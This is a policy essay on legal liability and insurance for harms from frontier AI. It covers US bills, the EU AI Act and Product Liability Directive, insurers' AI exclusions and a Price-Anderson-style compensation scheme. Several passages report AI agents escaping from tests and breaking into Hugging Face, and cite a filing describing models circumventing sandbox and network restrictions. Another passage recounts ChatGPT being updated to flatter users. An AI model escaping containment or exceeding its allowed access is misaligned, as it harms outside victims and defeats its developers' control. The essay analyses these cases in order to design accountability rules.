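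Tsalidis's product liability bill offers a partial remedy by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If they could not produce these records, the court could assume that the records would have hurt their case. The court would also consider whether the testing had been thorough and independent enough. A company could still design tests that it expected to pass, so Ramakrishnan is right that someone other than the developer needs to do some of the testing.

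### A shield in return for private oversight

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a body failed to enforce its standards, the government could withdraw its licence, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection.

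Ball's exchange is better for the public than SB 3444, which let each developer write its own plan. It would also address Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits, because a certified developer would not pay for other people's crimes. And it partly answers Weil's objection that legislatures know too little to write good rules, since specialists could revise private standards every few months.

In the warehouse case, the certified developer would owe nothing for omitting the further $5 million safeguard unless the certifying body had required it, whether or not it was worth buying. The quality of the standards therefore matters more than it would under any liability rule. Developers would choose which body to join and would probably pay its fees, so bodies could compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing their licences should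 discourage this, but it would be hard to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the leading developers, because they would all lose their protection at once.

The shield would also block many of the smaller lawsuits on which Weil's punitive damages depend. If customers' misuse of a model caused $50 million of damage, there would be no lawsuit in which a court could make the developer pay for the risk of something worse.

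Legislators have begun to adopt the oversight without the liability shield, as with Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators. Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems. Ball could object that developers will not volunteer for demanding checks if they get nothing in return, but a smaller reward than the shield might be enough. Courts could treat certification as rebuttable evidence of reasonable care. This would help a developer in most cases, but it would still have to pay if it had ignored a danger that its certifier missed.

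## The European Union: safety duties, product liability and a withdrawn proposal

American legislators are still arguing over rival liability bills, but the European Union has already decided that software makers must compensate some victims even if the makers were careful. The new rule covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation and enforces much of it, proposed a law that would have helped companies too, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

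### How the three laws were meant to fit together

The AI Act regulates AI before harm occurs. It imposes duties on developers and on some organisations that use AI, including a duty to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and regulators can fine those who break the rules. The Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, gives injured people a claim against the maker of a defective product. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault. The AI Act applies directly across the EU, but each of the 27 member states has to write a directive into its own law.

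| | AI Act | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Safety duties, with fines | Compensation for injuries from defective products, without proof of fault | Easier proof of fault in national courts |
| Who could claim damages under it | Nobody | Individuals | Individuals and companies, under national law |
| Status | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Withdrawn in October 2025 |

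Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort patients by urgency, and a woman having a heart attack waits for hours. If the system was defective, she can sue its maker under the product liability rules. If the system worked but the staff used it carelessly, she has to prove the hospital's fault. The AI Liability Directive was meant for that kind of claim. The Commission's original product liability proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describes the directive as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims.

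### The AI Act's duties and fines

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, though the act exempts some open-source models from these duties. Models with "systemic risk" cannot be exempted, and their developers must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse the model), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Developers do not need permission to release a model.

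The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Those laws cover only disasters, but the EU's definition of systemic risk also includes large-scale damage to public health or fundamental rights, so a chatbot that harmed many teenagers' mental health could qualify. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them ten days to report a death they suspect their model caused. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the code.

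These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. OpenAI withdrew one of those models, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT long before that deadline.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

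The actual limit is lower for now, because the act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year and these companies are growing fast. A developer that took in $10 billion last year could be fined at most $300 million. That could still deter the developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain $20 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests. It would run the tests if it saw more than a one in fifteen chance of a $300 million fine. But the Commission's fines in competition cases usually fall well below the legal maximum, and none of the money from a fine under the act would go to people the model had harmed.

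### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office began its supervision of general-purpose models by requesting information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.

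On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one that people have downloaded.

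In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or withdrawn any models, which is unsurprising after four months.

Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This may one day apply to Anthropic, which has promised to publish its judgement of the danger from its models but has kept the option of releasing them anyway. The act does not automatically ban a model because its developer calls it very dangerous, but the Commission could use the statement as evidence that the developer knew of a risk it had to reduce.

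Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the Hugging Face break-in, since the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer has no duty to contain a model until containment has failed, which makes little sense as a way to prevent escapes. The Commission has a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because OpenAI was already selling it.

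### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product, so developers in Europe will find it hard to argue, as OpenAI does in California, that a chatbot is only a service. The preamble, printed in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that software is a product even if customers use it over the internet, and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Users of free versions have the same rights as subscribers. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

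People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private data, and damage to property not used only for work. The maker cannot limit this liability by contract, so the cap of $100 or a year's fees in OpenAI's American terms would have no effect. The maker also pays no less if a criminal contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw, though a court can reduce the award if the victim was at fault.

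Claims over a chatbot's bad advice may still be difficult because the directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's advice, and courts will have to decide whether that is right. The victim has a good reply, since a person wrote the column and the newspaper only printed it, while a chatbot's software produces its answers. The victim could also cite the directive's preamble, which says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

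Britain may follow. On 8 October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### Evidence and presumptions

As in American product liability law, the claimant has to prove a defect and its link to the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect in foreseeable use, which includes the predictable behaviour of children. A maker cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable danger. These rules would weaken a defence like OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

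Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if this is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile documents, and the court can protect its trade secrets. This is a large change in countries such as Germany, where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Germany's new law also lets courts demand evidence from suppliers and regulators who are not part of the lawsuit, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

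The directive also tells courts to presume some facts in the claimant's favour, unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
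| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause that kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Disclosure rules alone would reward companies for not testing their models, as Ramakrishnan fears, because a company that never ran tests has no results to withhold. The AI Act helps by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them. If a court treats that duty as a mandatory safety rule, a developer that skipped the tests could face both a fine and a presumption that its model was defective.

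The last presumption will probably matter most in AI cases. Under the preamble, a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works, but she still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In the earlier example, in which a chatbot caused one in three cases of suicidal planning among its users, the statistics alone would not be enough.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Showing that it failed to look for the defect is not enough. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

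### Which models and which countries

The new rules do not cover a model that was on the market before 9 December 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, unless the developer later modifies it substantially. An update counts as substantial if it changes the product in a way the developer did not foresee in its risk assessment and makes it more dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, might have met this test. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most of the chatbots people use.

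At least four of the 27 member states have passed the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, with drafts under way in twelve more states. Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia in November, but appears to have missed Lithuania and Germany. Some others may finish in time. However, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December.

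A directive generally does not bind companies in a country that has not yet passed a law to implement it. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim may still lose and could then sue the state. In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice held that Italy could owe compensation to workers whose bankrupt employers had not paid them, because the state had failed to implement a directive protecting their wages. Taxpayers in a country that implements a directive late could therefore end up paying for harm that a chatbot caused.

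### The proposal the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* describes rebuttable presumptions that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach was linked to the harm.

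The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and it published the formal notice that October. The announcement came after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have played a part but argues that the proposal was already in trouble. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules.

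Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the directive set only minimum standards and member states could have gone further in different ways. But national laws can differ even more without it, so her argument supports a uniform regulation better than no EU rule.

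The product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss, discrimination, or property and data that belong to a business. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who face discrimination by AI, and who would have found it easier to sue under the withdrawn directive. EU equality law already lets applicants shift the burden of proof to the employer, but they first need facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. The withdrawn directive could have given applicants access to evidence about the hiring software.

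The product rules also do not cover damage to reputation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. A European in his position would have to rely on national defamation law.

### An injured user and a hacked company

Suppose a student in Hamburg with epilepsy asks a chatbot released in 2027 about his medicine, and it gives him a schedule that halves his dose. He follows it, has a seizure, breaks his arm, and loses €8,000 in wages from his part-time job. He shows the court his conversations with the chatbot, which make his claim plausible, and the court orders the developer to hand over its tests of medical advice. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If the tests show that the model often gave such advice, he can use them to prove the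 defect directly. Seizures are a typical result of cutting this kind of medicine, so the court would probably presume causation too.

The developer would argue that its chatbot only supplied information and that the user should have asked his doctor. If a court rejects the first argument, it may still reduce his award because of the second. He could recover lost wages and, under German law, compensation for pain without showing that anyone at the company was careless. His health insurer could claim the cost of treatment.

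Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and break into a software company in Lyon. The company spends €300,000 on repairs and loses €200,000 in orders. It cannot claim under the product liability rules because it is not an individual. It can complain to the AI Office, which might fine the developer, but the company would receive none of the fine.

That leaves French negligence law. French courts can award compensation for purely financial losses, so the lost orders are less of an obstacle than in California. German law would be less favorable to the company because it generally protects property and other listed rights but not lost business. In either country the company would have to prove the developer's fault, mostly from the developer's own documents, and it would probably see far fewer of them than an American plaintiff would. Even with a valid claim, the company might decide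 that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost.

The withdrawn directive would have helped this company less than its supporters suggest. The directive's disclosure rules covered high-risk systems, which do not include an agent in a security test. Its presumption of causation would have added little because OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

### The renewed calls for a liability law

Several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have said that the agent incidents exposed gaps in the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute summarised their position in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), saying that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers run harmful experiments. Voss has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

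Virkkunen said repeatedly at the Dublin summit in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. It may be enough to prevent some attacks, but it does not compensate anyone for those that still happen. The Commission could more reasonably argue that it should wait to see how the product liability rules work before adding to them. But its first evaluation is not due until December 2030 and will provide little evidence about companies, which cannot claim under those rules. The member states' failure to agree is a more serious obstacle, and there is no sign yet that the incidents have changed their minds.

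If legislators try again, they should revise the 2022 text. To help the company in Lyon, a law would have to cover models still in testing and, when an agent escapes, either presume fault or remove the need to prove it. The main objection is that businesses, unlike most individuals, can insure their own property and data and include the premium in their prices. Leaving them to do so is reasonable as long as insurers are willing to cover attacks by AI agents.

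## Insurance for AI harm and the model of nuclear power

Insurers became less willing to cover AI in 2025 and 2026, so a European company harmed by a runaway AI agent may soon be unable to rely on its own policy. Developers can insure themselves against claims from people they harm, but the available cover is small compared with what they might owe. The United States faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when electricity companies could not insure nuclear reactors, and Congress responded with a scheme that still operates.

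### How a premium affects safety

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to others, up to a limit. The policyholder pays a premium every year even if nothing goes wrong, so the risk of a future disaster becomes a current expense.

A hypothetical developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected loss is $20 million, and an insurer that adds half again for its own costs and profit charges $30 million. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve the chance of harm. If the insurer can check that the safeguard works, it cuts the premium to $15 million, and the developer saves $10 million overall by buying the safeguard. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays at $30 million and the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, since the insurer would pay for the disaster. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Without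 insurance, a developer rich enough to pay the $2 billion would buy the safeguard, because it would cut the expected loss by $10 million. So insurance makes a rich company more careful only if the insurer can judge its precautions. But even a crude premium makes a judgment-proof company, like the one in the first section's example, pay a cost that would otherwise fall on victims.

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, and frontier AI has produced few. Insurers also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. Thousands of businesses now use the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but worries about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

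Some losses are also too large to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the paper.

Trout's review of past disasters suggests that insurers cope much better with risks they have recognised. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. After the break-ins of 2026, insurers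 can no longer overlook the risk of agents escaping from tests, but they still have little idea how often an escape will cause serious damage.

### Exclusions and new policies

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays if, for example, a customer is injured. Older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

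In 2025 the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that Berkley's version denies cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard policy wording that most American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation.

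Insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number overstates how much cover has disappeared, because a filing allows an insurer to use the wording but does not require it to. AIG told its regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (April 2026) found that many traditional policies still covered AI losses. The largest broker, Marsh, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

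Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but the limits are low. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for over $110 million because an AI summary in its search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Some of the new policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out every frontier model. Cyber insurance usually excludes physical injury, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, a general policy with the new exclusion and an ordinary cyber policy might both fail to cover the harm.

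Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that insurers are already asking for evidence of safety, including records of bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. A policy may turn a company's answers to the insurer into promises, and the insurer can then refuse a claim if they prove false. This gives the company a reason to answer honestly, but the victim may go unpaid if it doesn't. To prevent this, a law that made cover compulsory would have to require insurers to pay victims first and recover the money from the company afterwards.

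### The cover that OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, according to Liberal.gr's summary. The figure is uncertain, because News Anyway's *The $8 Billion AI Lawsuit That Could Reshape Global Finance* (2026) mentions another account that puts the amount much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. It would provide about $9 million for each of the 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits in California, if there were no other claims.

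Both companies had considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it does not bring in an outsider to check the developer's safety.

The developers have little cover mainly because insurers will not sell them more. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

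Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to go public in October 2026. It said it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, might be able to cover a catastrophe (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be left with "potentially significant uninsured losses" (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Neither article gives the amount of Anthropic's insurance cover.

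But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Trout wrote in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic unless investors rescued them, but this no longer seems true of Anthropic. However, Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers could file claims alongside its victims.

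No amount of insurance would have covered everything these companies have been accused of. California does not allow insurers to pay for a company's wilful wrongs or for punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay those Weil proposes for risks of harm too large to compensate.

### The Price-Anderson Act

American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors in the 1950s because they could not insure them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to compensate the public after an accident and to encourage investment by capping each operator's liability (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*).

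The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides this coverage, and the limit applies to the site's whole lifetime. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service (2025)). With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, the owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor (NRC). The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress must decide whether to provide further relief.

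| Invented $50 billion nuclear accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the damaged plant | $0.5 billion |
| Second layer, from the owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the same owners | $0.8 billion |
| Left to the victims, unless Congress pays | $33.7 billion |

The owner of the damaged reactor would contribute about $166 million, which is a third of one per cent of the damage and no more than the owner of a distant reactor would contribute. The damaged reactor's owner would also lose its plant, which may be a stronger reason to prevent accidents than the contribution.

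The act also simplifies claims. Many countries make the operator alone liable for a nuclear accident. The American act has a similar effect, because the operator's insurance and the second layer cover anyone a court might hold responsible, including the reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve. After the most serious accidents, defendants cannot argue that they took reasonable care. Victims bring their claims in one federal court and, unlike the families in the Character.AI bankruptcy, do not compete with the operator's lenders for the money.

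The evidence that insurance makes nuclear plants safer is encouraging but limited. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more where it finds problems. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the government's safety reports. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. An official 1975 study had estimated once in 20,000, but a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This shows that insurers can judge a rare danger well, but not that they reduced it, because the NRC also regulates the plants strictly. Sharing the bill for accidents may have helped too, since it gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but operators did not set up their own inspection body until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

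Critics call the act a subsidy (EBSCO), and they are right that operators pay nothing for the risk above the cap. The subsidy's value depends on how likely a huge accident is. An accident that caused $100 billion of damage would exceed the cap by about $84 billion. If each reactor had a one in 100,000 chance per year of such an accident, the free cover would be worth about $840,000 per reactor each year. At one in a million, it would be worth about $84,000. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065.

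### A similar scheme for AI

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If ten of them split a second layer of $15 billion equally, each would owe $1.5 billion after a disaster. Equal shares make sense for reactors of similar size, but AI developers would need to pay in proportion to something like the computing power they use. The scheme could exempt the smallest developers, as Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the second layer.

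The timing of the payments is a bigger problem. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so it doesn't make them pay for the risk in advance, and it works only if they can still pay afterward. Anthropic told investors that an incident at any developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors*). Developers' revenues might therefore fall just when they had to pay. An AI fund should collect at least part of the money in advance.

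A radiation leak comes from a known site, but the source of an AI-assisted attack may be hard to identify. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward. If every developer contributed to a fund, it could pay victims once a court accepted that a frontier model had caused a catastrophe, even if nobody could prove which model. Payment could depend on a threshold, such as the $1 billion of damage used in several of the state laws and bills. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far below that, so ordinary law would still have to deal with harms of its size.

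The liability cap is the part of Price-Anderson least suited to AI. Congress introduced it to attract investors who were avoiding nuclear power, but investors are not avoiding AI. A cap of $16 billion would protect about seven-eighths of the money Anthropic had before its share sale. Trout has argued elsewhere for limited liability, and thinks a high limit would do little harm because, beyond some level of damages, the prospect of paying more would hardly make developers more careful. But a law can require insurance up to a set amount and still leave the company liable for the rest, as Germany and Japan do with nuclear operators.

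Some industry officials want the government to cover losses beyond what insurers will pay. If the government did this for free, it would repeat the nuclear subsidy. If it charged developers according to their risk, as Trout suggests, the charge would work like the tax described in the first section, and the risk would be just as hard to estimate.

Insurers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspectors all oversee reactor operators. AI insurers could likewise set conditions and inspect laboratories, but developers have most of the expertise they need. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to an insurer they jointly own. Those engineers would be inspecting their own employers or their employers' rivals, so the government should still set minimum standards.

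### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

In his paper, Trout first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, then considers whether insurers could correct those problems. He expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason, but found others more important for the leading developers. They are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from safety research they pay for, and founders tend to be overconfident. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

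If he is right, premiums alone would not change much either. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so a year's premium would equal roughly one day's revenue. Insurance would therefore have to work mainly through the conditions that insurers attach to it.

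| When insurers tend to reduce harm | Does frontier AI fit? |
|---|---|
| They have a few large customers that can supply good data | Yes |
| Policies are large, above roughly $100 million | Only for the largest developers, and supply is short |
| Liability is clear and strict | Mostly not, because victims usually have to prove negligence |
| The customer controls the danger | For escapes from tests, but less so for criminal misuse |
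| The risk changes slowly | No |
| The insurer is a specialist, ideally owned by its customers | Only small specialists so far |

Courts often judge reasonable care by what the industry does, so under a negligence rule an insurer that covered every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Under strict liability, it could save money only by preventing harm or by disputing that a model caused it.

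Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety at frontier developers only if the law required the right kind. If every company that builds or uses AI had to buy $100 million of cover, insurers could exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He would rather require only the few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, for at least $2 billion, and bar them from using captives. He expects insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million each. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers did not form the mutual.

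Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one, since cyber insurers have had little success making similar distinctions. Trout replies that insurers can still charge more for larger operations and require particular safeguards. This only partly answers the objection. A premium based on size gives a developer a reason to do less, but not to do the same work more safely, and insurers that require safeguards still have to know which ones are effective.

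### Cover before internal use

Reactor owners need insurance before they start a reactor. A law that required AI developers to buy insurance only when they release a model would be too late for escapes during testing, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic told investors that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". An insurer covering such tests could require a developer to stop testing after any escape until the insurer's engineers had checked the repair.

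Earlier cover would also avoid disputes over dates. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while they are in force, and some exclude conduct before a certain date. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Help Net Security that after a merger, neither the old policy nor the new one may cover a claim about conduct both before and after the deal. Harm from a model trained before a takeover and released after it could go uninsured for this reason. The law could prevent this by requiring one policy to cover a model from training onwards.

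The main objection to requiring insurance is that it would give insurers a veto over research. A developer that could not find cover would have to stop, with no right of appeal, and the public could not vote the insurer out. Some would welcome that, since investors should perhaps not run a risk that no insurer will accept at any price. But insurers also refuse risks they do not understand, as they did with reactors before 1957. A law that requires cover should therefore also guarantee that someone will sell it.

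Small firms would find the premiums hardest to pay. Trout puts the annualised revenue of the developer Cohere at about $100 million in 2025, less than the $120 million minimum premium for $2 billion of cover. Even a tenth of that cover would cost $12 million to $20 million a year. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the state safety laws, would exempt most startups. The few above it would be the hardest to deal with, because a small firm with a dangerous model is the least able to pay its victims. The government could subsidise part of such a firm's premium, preferably on condition that the firm met the same safety requirements as large developers.
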